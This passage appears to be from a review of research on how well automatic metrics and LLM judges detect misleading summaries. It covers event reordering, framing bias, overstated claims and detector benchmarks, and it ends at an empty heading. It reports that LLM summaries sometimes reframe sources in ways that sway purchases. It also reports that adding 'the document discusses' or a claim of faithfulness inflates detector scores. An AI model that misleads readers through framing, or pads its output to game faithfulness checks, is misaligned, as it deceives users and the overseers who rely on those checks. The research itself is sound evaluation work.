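Many programs worked like this one before language models became the usual way to summarize. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 16 such systems. Two annotators checked each summary for five kinds of problem, and 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one.

| Problem | Example | Share of summaries | Best existing metric | New check |
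|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | "That's why" refers to the failed climbs | 3.9% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Such a word refers to nothing clear | "He eats an apple", when "he" could be either of two people | 15.4% | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| A linking word or fragment joins things that don't belong together | "More than 200 climbers have died / to clean up the trash" | 1.1% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
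| A linking word or fragment has lost its other half | A summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 10.7% | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| The summary misleads in some other way | A summary suggests that football players and wrestlers won a steak-eating contest | 4.9% | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The last two columns show how well automatic scores correlated with the annotators' labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing metrics: ROUGE, BERTScore (which compares embeddings), two entailment checkers and one question-based detector. Across all the problems combined, BERTScore reached 0.37, while the other four ranged from only −0.04 to 0.17. A metric that checks each sentence separately has no unsupported sentence to flag here, because every sentence appears word for word in the source.

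Their metric, ExtEval, adds up four checks. Two compare what words such as "he" and "that" refer to in the summary and in the source. The third detects linking words and fragments whose neighboring text is missing, and the fourth measures how far the summary's average sentiment is from the article's. The total correlated at 0.54 with the annotators' overall judgment. This figure may be slightly inflated, because the annotators saw suggestions from the same tool that ExtEval uses to work out what "he" and "that" refer to, although they had instructions to treat the suggestions with caution.

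ExtEval works best when a summary contains a word that depends on missing text. It helps little with the case in the last row of the table, where every sentence reads normally but the overall impression is wrong. Today's language models seldom start a summary with a stray "but", so their misleading arrangements are probably mostly of this last kind.

Of the systems compared, a program that copied an article's first three sentences produced the fewest problems. Two programs that picked whichever sentences or fragments best matched a human-written summary produced the most. Each piece they picked was a good choice, but the pieces came from different parts of the article and no longer fitted together.

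### What readers add

Writers leave out connections they expect readers to infer, and readers usually infer the right ones. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He et al., 2026) draws on psychological research on how readers organize events by time, place, people, causes and goals, and fill the gaps between them. The same habit produces false beliefs when a rewrite changes which statements are next to each other.

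The order of sentences can suggest a cause. Suppose a patient's record says "She fell at home. She began taking drug D." If the sentences are reversed, most readers will suspect that D made her fall.

Putting two facts side by side can also mislead, even if their order doesn't change. "Pressure fell more on D. Eleven patients on D stopped because of dizziness" suggests that low blood pressure made these patients dizzy. That may be true, but it isn't in the drug D passage.

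Emphasis mostly affects comparisons. A summary could spend three sentences on blood pressure and end with "some patients in both groups stopped because of dizziness". That is true if eleven patients stopped in one group and two in the other, but it makes the dizziness sound minor and unrelated to D.

Language models fill in gaps too. Hu and colleagues found that 12 of 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families accepted more than 65% of rumors that no true fragment established on its own. An LLM judge may therefore draw the same false conclusion as a human reader and fail to flag the summary.

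### Stories in the wrong order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether evaluators notice a changed order. It has 1,303 items, of which 637 come from books and 666 from television transcripts. Each item pairs a long source, about 4,200 words on average, with a correct summary of about 260 words and several misleading versions. The researchers made these versions as follows:

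1. GPT-4o-mini splits the correct summary into separate events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the events to a chosen degree.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text by adding one event at a time, with instructions to treat each as the next thing that happened. It receives the events singly because it often failed to keep the shuffled order when it could see the whole list.
4. GPT-4o-mini also rewrites every text, correct or misleading, with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback.

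The rewrites in the last step keep the meaning but change how it is told, so an evaluator can't succeed just by penalizing any text that orders events differently from the source.

The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs that have swapped places. For *n* events,

shuffle degree = reversed pairs ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2].

In the paper's example, Mike hits Amy, they break up, and Amy goes to the movies with John. The misleading version puts the movies first, then the hitting, then the breakup, which makes it sound as if the outing provoked Mike. The outing comes before two events that it actually followed, so two of the three pairs of events are reversed and the degree is 0.67.

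Each correct summary has four misleading versions, which differ in the share of event pairs whose order is reversed: 0.80 to 0.90 (easy), 0.55 to 0.65 (medium), 0.30 to 0.40 (hard) and 0.05 to 0.15 (extreme). A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so an easy version reverses 36 to 40 of them and an extreme version reverses 3 to 6. Versions with fewer reversals are harder to detect because they stay closer to the correct summary.

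Annotators checked the versions of 50 items. At each level of difficulty, they judged that 96% to 100% of the misleading texts differed in meaning from the correct summary, 98% to 100% kept the events intact, and 94% to 98% read smoothly. They also judged that 98% to 100% of the rewrites kept their meaning. These are good results, though each annotator covered a separate half of the sample, and they had compared their standards on only five items. They also didn't test whether readers blame the wrong person or infer a false cause, and a random shuffle will sometimes swap two events that are barely related.

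Some of these texts are close to fabrication. A version that says Mike hit Amy *after* she went out with John contradicts the source. If it only tells the events in that order, the reader infers the false sequence. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to avoid unnecessary linking phrases, so most of the texts probably only imply the order. In either case, a good enough evaluator could find the error by comparing the two full texts, because the source contains the true order.

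The evaluators that Zheng and colleagues tested were not good enough. The table gives the AUROC for a selection of them:

| Evaluator | What it checks | Easy | Extreme | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 0.509 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| SummaC, untrained version | Sentences | 0.511 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 0.565 | 0.557 | 0.559 |
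| AlignScore | Sentences | 0.565 | 0.563 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as a judge | Whole text | 0.611 | 0.544 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-32B as a judge | Whole text | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | Whole text | 0.688 | 0.586 | 0.642 |

FActScore's result follows from arithmetic. It averages its verdicts on separate claims, and an average doesn't depend on the order of the numbers in it. If *g*(*c*ⱼ) is the verdict on claim *c*ⱼ and π is any reordering of the *n* claims, then

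(1/*n*) Σⱼ *g*(*c*_π(*j*)) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *g*(*c*ⱼ).

Even a perfect fact checker would give both the correct summary and the shuffled one 100%. AUROC counts a tie as half, so the checker would score exactly 0.5. The same GPT-4o-mini reaches 0.642 when it reads the whole text, so splitting the text into claims discards information the model could have used.

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv do slightly better than chance, but probably not because they detect the changed order. If they did, they should do better on heavily shuffled texts, as the judges do. Their scores hardly change between the easy and extreme levels. Their slight advantage may come from small differences in style, since people wrote the television recaps and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading versions.

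No one seems to have published MontageLie results for newer judges. The November 2025 conference version reports nothing later than Qwen3, and all its judges are now well behind current models. Within the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 0.509 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.635 for the 32-billion one, so a current frontier model would probably beat 0.642, perhaps by a lot. It could not fix FActScore, because that method's limit does not depend on the strength of the model.

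### Checking events and descriptions separately

Zheng and colleagues also propose a remedy, DoveScore, which splits an output into descriptions and events. A description, such as "the patients were 65 to 80", has no place in a sequence, so DoveScore only checks whether the source supports it. For events, such as "she fell at home" and "she began taking D", it also checks whether the output puts them in the same order as the source. The final score is a weighted form of precision that covers both the individual facts and the order of events.

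The paper reports that DoveScore beats the existing claim-by-claim and sentence-by-sentence methods by over 8%. This probably means 8 AUROC points, since the paper writes other AUROC differences as percentages. That would put DoveScore at about 0.65, roughly level with GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text. DoveScore's advantage over such a judge is that it can show an editor which facts or events are wrong.

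DoveScore also addresses only the order of events. It has no basis for penalizing a summary that says two patients on placebo stopped because of dizziness but leaves out the eleven on D who did, or one that puts a parking shortage next to plans for a garage.

### Changed tone and emphasis

Shuffled stories show what evaluators can miss, but not how often AI systems mislead through arrangement. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how often this happens. The researchers had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, and looked for two changes.

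The first is a change of tone, which the study calls framing. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and a summary counted as reframed if its label differed from the source's.

The other is giving too much weight to the beginning of the source. The researchers cut each source into thirds and used embeddings to measure how similar the summary was to each. A summary counted as overweighting the start if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than to the middle third. For example, a review might open with praise and end with complaints, and the summary might report mainly the praise.

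| Model | Reviews reframed | Interviews reframed | Reviews, start overweighted | Interviews, start overweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

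On average, the models reframed 26.42% of summaries and overweighted the start in 10.12%. The two models from 2025, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3, overweighted the start far more often than the older four, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Labeling errors could explain a good part of the measured reframing. In a check on 500 reviews, Alessa and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's rating agreed with the reviewer's own stars 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, at least one label would be wrong in about 15% of pairs (1 − 0.92²). The reframing rate for Llama-3-8B on reviews was 14.5%. GPT-4o-mini's errors on a review and on the summary of that review are probably related, so labeling errors should affect fewer than 15% of pairs, but it is still hard to tell how much of the 14.5% is real.

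A changed label also doesn't show how the tone changed. The model may have dropped the complaints, moved them to the end, replaced "terrible" with "disappointing" or made something up, and only some of these changes involve arrangement.

### Effects on what people buy

To test whether such changes matter, the researchers showed 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the original reviews, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The paper's abstract calls this "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. The relative increase is about 60% (83.7 ÷ 52.3 = 1.6).

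This large effect comes from an uncommon error. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a press release about the study, explains that the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes. For the four older models, Alessa and colleagues found that only 3.7% to 4.0% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment therefore shows that a badly reframed summary can change a decision, but it does not show that AI summaries in general raise sales by a third or more.

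The study also compared altered summaries with full reviews instead of with accurate summaries, so some of the difference could come from summarization itself. For instance, a short, tidy text might make any product sound better.

### Fair selection and distortion

One of the study's peer reviewers objected that highlighting parts of a text or slightly shifting its tone may be reasonable editorial judgment. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen tasks where this shouldn't apply, since a summary of a review should keep the opinion expressed in the review, and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The reply is convincing for reviews, but the paper's editor rejected the claim about interviews, writing, "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization."

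One remedy in the study is to summarize the beginning, middle and end of a source separately and give each about a third of the summary. This stops a model from leaving out the end of a long review, but in a summary of an interview it could give the host's introduction as much space as the guest's main admission.

Another possible standard is the writer's own emphasis. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) argue that journalists choose morally loaded words on purpose and that a news summary should keep them to preserve the writer's intended judgment. This standard suits opinion pieces, whose readers want to know what the writer thinks. It works less well when the source gives an important fact little prominence. The drug D passage mentions dizziness last, and a summary that copied this emphasis could reduce the side effect to half a sentence.

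The standard does help interpret measurements of framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, built a large benchmark of framing in AI news summaries because existing evaluations mostly overlook selective emphasis. But a slant in a summary doesn't show that the model added it, since a faithful summary of a slanted article will have the same slant.

We can sometimes show that a selection is arbitrary without deciding what the right one would be. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, took 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one in favor, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. By one measure of similarity, BERTScore, its overviews favored whichever article came first. The order of the articles is not a good reason to give one side more weight.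 A model that passes this test could still be misleading, since it could leave out the same side every time.

For a single source, whether a summary misleads depends on what a reader would come to believe, and people disagree about that. Zhang and colleagues' annotators called 149 summaries misleading for reasons other than faulty references or links. Both annotators agreed on only 79 of them, even after seeing each other's reasons. Annotators might agree more on a narrower question, such as whether a summary suggests that dizziness was more common on D or on placebo.

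Comparisons are the clearest case. A summary for a blood pressure specialist can fairly leave out dizziness, but if it gives the dizziness count for placebo, it has to give the count for D too.

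## How detectors perform on overstated claims

Unlike an omission, an overstated claim puts a sentence in the output that a detector can reject. Ordinary benchmarks can't show how often detectors reject such sentences, because their overstated summaries usually also differ from the faithful ones in length, style and content, and any of these differences could explain the scores.

### Controlled edits

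Researchers can isolate the cause by changing one feature of a sentence and keeping the rest. If someone deletes "may" from "D may lower the risk of stroke", the verdict should change. If they rewrite the sentence as "With D, the risk of stroke may be lower", it should not. Two fractions summarize the results of many such edits:

*sensitivity* = meaning-changing edits that change the verdict ÷ all meaning-changing edits

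*invariance* = meaning-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged ÷ all meaning-preserving edits

Neither fraction means much alone. A judge that calls every sentence faithful, or one that flags every sentence, never changes its verdict, so its invariance is a perfect 1 and its sensitivity is 0. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, includes a similar case. RAGAS, a faithfulness metric that here used Claude Haiku 4.5, gave less than full marks to all 20 answers in a test. These included every bad answer, but also five that the study's author considered free of unsupported claims.

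At the other extreme, a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, even a change of formatting, has a sensitivity of 1 and an invariance of 0. Averaging the two fractions doesn't help, because both kinds of useless judge get 0.5. A judge that ignores meaning and changes its verdict after a random share *p* of edits has sensitivity *p* and invariance 1 − *p*, which also average 0.5. A more informative figure is

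sensitivity − (1 − invariance),

which shows how much more often the verdict changes after a real change of meaning than after a harmless one. It is zero for all of these judges.

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of overstatement that measures both fractions on the same judges. They write that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges never measured sensitivity, but *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several precedents. For BUMP (2023), people inserted one error into each of 889 news summaries. In FBI (2024), LLM judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the answers that researchers had deliberately made worse. Gharsallah and colleagues' own test makes answers worse in steps, for instance by moving the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July to August and then from 1776 to 1781. These edits mostly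 test whether a detector can find fabrications, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed how much each sentence claimed.

### Testing seven judges

Their test has four steps:

1. A language model edited scientific sentences, either in one of seven ways that should make a claim broader or stronger, or in one of five that should leave it unchanged.
2. A model from a different family checked that each edit kept the facts and changed only what it was supposed to change.
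3. Three people compared each edited sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed.
4. Seven judges, from neither of those two families, graded the sentences.

The annotators labeled 478 pairs. The results include only the edits that most annotators agreed had the intended effect, which were 246 of the 288 overstating edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones.

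The third step matters because a model can't be trusted to decide which edits count as overstatements. An earlier version of the test kept an edit only if the checking model judged that the new claim went further than the original. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim firmer without widening it. Each time, it identified the change but classed it as unimportant. A test built this way would contain only the overstatements that a model can already detect. *SANE* (2026) generates edits automatically to test faithfulness judges and uses GPT-5.2 to validate its test cases, so it could have this problem if GPT-5.2 has the same weakness.

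The harmless edits lost more items because Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds that made sentences longer, after the three annotators disagreed about them too often. One annotator thought that describing aerosols as "the artificially designed particles" changed the claim, while the others rarely objected to such additions. The remaining harmless edits changed only formatting, formality or clause order. Real paraphrases change more than that, so the judges' invariance is probably lower on real text than in this test.

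The judges gave grades, which the researchers converted into yes-or-no verdicts using a separate cutoff for each judge. They compared the judges at cutoffs where each kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. Without this rule, an erratic judge could look more sensitive than a consistent one.

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the overstating ones. The table gives the figures for each kind of edit, with examples based on drug D.

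| Edit | Example | Usable edits | Share that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some patients" becomes "all patients" | 31 of 32 | 0.445 |
| Extend to another domain | "hypertension" becomes "heart disease" | 25 of 25 | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | "after 12 weeks, pressure was lower" becomes "pressure was lower" | 33 of 35 | 0.379 |
| Shift the tense | "pressure fell" becomes "pressure falls" | 26 of 45 | 0.358 |
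| Widen the population | "adults aged 65 to 80" becomes "adults" | 34 of 42 | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | "lowered" becomes "substantially lowered" | 49 of 51 | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | 48 of 58 | 0.210 |
| Make a harmless change | "patients got dizzy" becomes "patients experienced dizziness" | 96 of 190 | 0.055 |

The judges caught only 21% of deleted hedges. They also changed their verdict after 5.5% of harmless edits, so only about 16 percentage points of that 21% clearly reflect the missing hedge.

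Readers found many of the tense shifts harmless, and only 58% were usable. The 0.358 figure excludes the rest, so accepting them does not count against a judge. The figure is also based on very few sentences.

### Differences between the judges

In Chen and colleagues' division of the overstating edits, scope covers quantifiers, domains, populations and tense, and strength covers conditions, intensifiers and hedges.

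| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity, scope | Sensitivity, strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
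| Average | 0.945 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, though it still missed 44% of the overstatements. It was also the least consistent, repeating its grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same sentence again, even at temperature 0. But random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity, because the model changed its verdict after only 8% of the harmless edits.

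Some of the differences between judges come from how they use the grading scale. GLM 4.7 Flash's grades were so bunched together that only two cutoffs were usable. At the cutoff that met the 90% rule, its invariance was 0.979, well above the minimum. If its grades had been more spread out, a looser cutoff might have caught more overstatements without raising too many false alarms.

### Are scope and strength one quantity?

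The average gap between scope and strength is 0.121. It is positive for all seven judges, though only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Recalculating the average on random resamples of the original sentences gives a range of 0.052 to 0.189. Before running the test, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and decided that anything below 0.10 would refute their idea. The measured gap is slightly above that threshold, but the range extends below it.

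Length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Scope edits and strength edits both typically changed a sentence's length by about 5%, and the gap appears whether the edit lengthened the sentence (0.149) or shortened it (0.073).

The gap is relevant to a dispute about how to measure overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026) gives each claim in a scientific paper a single score for how far its wording exceeds the evidence. In theory, one scale can represent both vagueness and hedging, because each makes a claim true in more possible situations. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) instead describes a claim by its hypothesis, its strength, the boundary within which it applies, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated", so that a writer can correct each separately.

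Chen and colleagues treat their result as evidence against a single scale, but it doesn't prove that overstatement has two dimensions. The annotators said which sentence claimed too much, not by how much. Changing "some" to "all" may simply be a bigger overstatement than adding "substantially", and a judge that lowered its grade slightly for the added word would still count as missing it if the grade didn't cross the cutoff. Even so, the result is a reason to report quantifiers and hedges separately, because a developer who tested a judge only with strengthened quantifiers would think it twice as good as it is with hedges.

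The result also depends on how removed conditions are classified. Counting them under scope instead of strength leaves average sensitivity to scope at 0.38 but lowers sensitivity to strength from 0.26 to 0.22, so the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.16.

The new grouping, which moves removed conditions to scope, also fits the data better. It accounts for about 71% of the variation between the seven edits, up from 40% with the original division. This isn't strong evidence, because with only seven numbers some regrouping will always fit well. But it suggests a simpler description of the result, that the judges are especially poor at spotting missing hedges and added intensifiers.

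Deleting a condition changed the verdict more often than adding an intensifier did, which counts against the explanation that detectors miss dropped hedges because a deleted word leaves nothing to see. Models may instead represent the strength of a claim internally but not use it when they grade. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested this with 22 open-weight models. Simple linear estimators could read the strength of the evidence behind a clinical claim from a model's internal activations, but the models' stated grades did not match it. According to Chen and colleagues, though, that signal was largely lexical and did not carry over to new topics, so the models may have been registering typical words more than the strength of the evidence.

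### What the test leaves open

Chen and colleagues also report in their abstract that pressure to be accurate moves scope and strength in opposite directions, but they say in the body of the paper that they did not measure this. Their figures, a change of −0.09 for scope and +0.14 for strength, are predictions. If the predictions are right, a model told to be accurate would narrow its claims but state them more firmly. This untested effect could explain why asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

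They also predict that combining several judges, or having one judge vote repeatedly, would make verdicts more consistent but no more sensitive, though they haven't tested this either.

Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, and all are well behind the best current ones, so stronger judges would probably do better. In the pilot study with RAGAS, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many more added claims than Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the same answers. That comparison didn't test whether they notice lost hedges, though, and nobody seems to have published such a test with a frontier judge.

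In another respect, the test was easier than normal use, because Chen and colleagues asked the judges directly whether a claim went beyond its evidence. The question in a typical hallucination prompt is only whether the source supports a statement. The same models would probably miss more overstatements with a prompt like that.

More specific questions might help. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, one of which is whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" and so overstates a conclusion. Showing the judge both versions may help too. Direct comparison worked well for Belem and colleagues, though they used different models and edits from Chen and colleagues, whose judges graded each sentence separately. Anyone checking a summary also has the source, and could put each claim next to the sentence it came from.

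### Missed spans in SHAM-Bench

Controlled edits show whether a detector can recognize an overstatement, but not how well it detects errors models make on their own. *SHAM-Bench* (October 2026) collects 6,461 texts in which people have marked unsupported words. The texts come from six tasks, including summarization, translation and question answering.

The table gives F1 scores for seven detectors. The overall scores are averages over the six tasks. The last column covers only *FaithBench*, whose summaries come from ten language models.

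| Detector | Marking words, overall | Flagging sentences, overall | Flagging sentences, *FaithBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.493 |
| RAGTruth (Llama 2 13B) | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.349 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.363 |
| MiniCheck-7B | not applicable | 0.632 | 0.378 |
| AlignScore | not applicable | 0.595 | 0.348 |
| FAVA (Llama 2 7B) | 0.381 | 0.540 | 0.334 |
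| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.484 | 0.389 |

RAGTruth and LettuceDetect have an advantage on two of the six tasks and part of a third, because their training data came from the same collection. Both fell behind MiniCheck and PsiloQA on *FaithBench*, which they had not trained on. GPT-5-mini's performance varied the least from task to task. Letting it reason before answering raised its overall score for marking words from 0.425 to 0.498.

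None of these scores separates overstatement from fabrication. The closest thing to a breakdown is an analysis of what GPT-5-mini missed. People had marked 10,066 spans in the texts, and GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 of them. GPT-5.4 then sorted the 2,524 that it missed entirely:

- 64% were probably labeling errors by the people
- 14% were overgeneralizations
- 11% were unsupported details
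- 7% attributed something to the wrong source or person
- 3% were subjective language, such as calling a restaurant "cozy"

Excluding labeling errors, overgeneralization is the largest group, at about 40% of the remaining misses. The category includes changes in strength, scope and certainty, so it overlaps with several kinds of distortion.

It would be easy to read the 14% as the share of overgeneralizations that GPT-5-mini missed, but it is a share of the misses. About 353 of the missed spans were overgeneralizations (14% of 2,524). The miss rate is

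missed overgeneralizations ÷ (missed overgeneralizations + caught overgeneralizations),

and nobody sorted the caught spans. If 100 of them were overgeneralizations, GPT-5-mini missed 78% of all the overgeneralizations that people had marked (353 ÷ 453). If 3,000 were, it missed 11% (353 ÷ 3,353). The data are compatible with either.

The count of 353 is uncertain too. A model did the sorting, and its labeling errors include modest inferences, so it may have put some dropped hedges among them. The count also leaves out overstatements that people never marked. To get a real miss rate, researchers would need to sort a random sample of the caught spans in the same way, and preferably have people check both sets.

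### Responses to irrelevant wording

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives a reason to distrust small changes in a detector's score. It compared how six detectors, including SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, an early version of MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, responded to corrected errors and to harmless edits. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise when people corrected a faulty summary. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised most of the detectors' scores, often by as much as fixing the error did.

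Empty phrases had a similar effect. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and found "the document" and "document discusses". Adding "the document discusses" or a statement that the summary was faithful raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. In one example, picked because it was striking, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 and 0.76 to the same sentence followed by such a statement. If an empty phrase can change a score this much, a drop of 0.1 when a hedge is removed is hard to interpret.

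GPT-4o-mini performed much better, but like the judges that Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it encyclopedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, it gave a higher score to a true summary that contradicted the article than to a false one that matched it. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time.

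In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) edited summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that kept the meaning, such as using synonyms, simpler sentences or double negatives. The newer MiniCheck-7B's scores hardly changed, except after the double negatives. AlignScore often scored legal summaries much lower after paraphrasing.

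This follow-up measures only how little a detector's scores change, so a detector that gave every summary the same score would have come out best. MiniCheck-7B's steadiness is a good sign only if its score also changes when the meaning does. There seems to be no published test of either MiniCheck or AlignScore on controlled changes to hedges, scope or tense.

### Claims the source neither supports nor contradicts

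Some evidence suggests that detectors based on entailment will struggle with such changes. Overstated claims are usually neutral, and some detectors handle neutral claims badly. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a detector that uses an entailment model's probabilities to sort claims into "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence". To reach a verdict, it compares only two of the three probabilities:

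score = *P*(entailment) ÷ [*P*(entailment) + *P*(contradiction)].

Suppose the model assigns "D lowers the risk of stroke" a 96% probability of being neutral, 3% of being entailed and 1% of being contradicted. The score is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, so the detector outputs "support" even though the model assigns a 96% probability that the evidence neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

Of 1,025 clinical claims in the study that lacked enough evidence, the detector labeled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted, and got 5% right. For most of these 978 errors, the entailment model had given "neutral" a probability above 90%, so the fault lies more in the detector's formula than in the model. On the full collection of clinical claims, three language models were right 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 27% for the detector. SummaC and MiniCheck use different formulas, so the result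 doesn't directly apply to them.

Entailment scores also agree only loosely with people's judgments. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the best of three such scores correlated at 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness for 51 summaries of clinical trials. The correlations were weakest for ratings of unsupported claims, the category that would most naturally include overstatements.

Detectors often disagree about the same text, so a result for one kind of detector may not hold for the others. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported, and an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, so the judge accepted about 70% of the claims that MiniCheck rejected. MiniCheck could therefore be better or worse than Chen and colleagues' judges at catching a lost hedge.

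### Results by type of detector

In the table below, "untested" means that no controlled test seems to have been published. The percentages for LLM judges are the shares of overstating edits that changed the verdicts of Chen and colleagues' seven judges. The decimals for omission and the order of events are the chances of ranking a faulty text below a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Some misses" refers to the spans that GPT-5-mini overlooked in *SHAM-Bench*.

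Entailment detectors still count as untested on claims that have lost a hedge or an attribution. The closest result is from 2019, when McCoy and colleagues found that BERT usually accepted sentences that had lost either one, but BERT is an old model and was not being used as a detector.

| Distortion | Entailment detectors | Question-based detectors | Atomic-claim detectors | Span taggers | LLM judges |
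|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of a whole statement | Missed by design | Missed by design | Missed by design | Missed by design | 0.50 to 0.63, or 0.80 with a list of facts |
| Lost hedge | Untested | Untested | Untested | Some misses, rate unknown | 21% |
| Added intensifier | Untested | Untested | Untested | Some misses, rate unknown | 24% |
| Lost attribution | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
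| Association to cause | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Wider scope, including removed conditions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Some misses, rate unknown | 30% to 45% |
| Tense shift | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | 36% |
| Changed order of events | 0.52 to 0.57 | Untested | 0.51 | Untested | 0.59 to 0.64 |

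## Building an evaluation that covers every distortion

A detector that checks each output sentence against the source can't find omissions, and one that looks for source facts in the output can't find a dropped "may". An evaluation that covers both has to compare the source and the output several times. The table shows one way to do this, with results for the summary that omits the dizziness and says "D lowers the risk of stroke".

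| Step | What it can find | Model calls | Drug D summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the claims from both texts | Nothing yet | 2 | Four claims in the source, two in the summary |
| 2. Match them | Claims with no counterpart | 1 | The pressure and stroke claims match; the equal group sizes and the withdrawals have no counterpart |
| 3. Check support | Fabrication | 1 per output claim | Both claims pass |
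| 4. Compare each matched pair | Certainty inflation, scope inflation, tense shifts | 4 per output claim | The stroke claim has lost its hedges and its attribution |
| 5. Look for each unmatched source claim in the output | Omission | 1 to grade importance, then 1 per unmatched claim | The withdrawals are missing and matter; the group sizes are missing and don't |
| 6. Read the output as a whole | Misleading arrangement | 1 | It suggests that the trial measured strokes |

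The evaluation takes 5*n* + *u* + 5 calls for *n* output claims and *u* unmatched source claims. That is 17 calls for this summary and 145 for a longer one with 20 claims and 40 unmatched source claims, compared with one call for an ordinary LLM judge. Researchers have tested versions of most of these steps separately, but no one seems to have published a test of all six together.

### Extracting claims without losing their qualifiers

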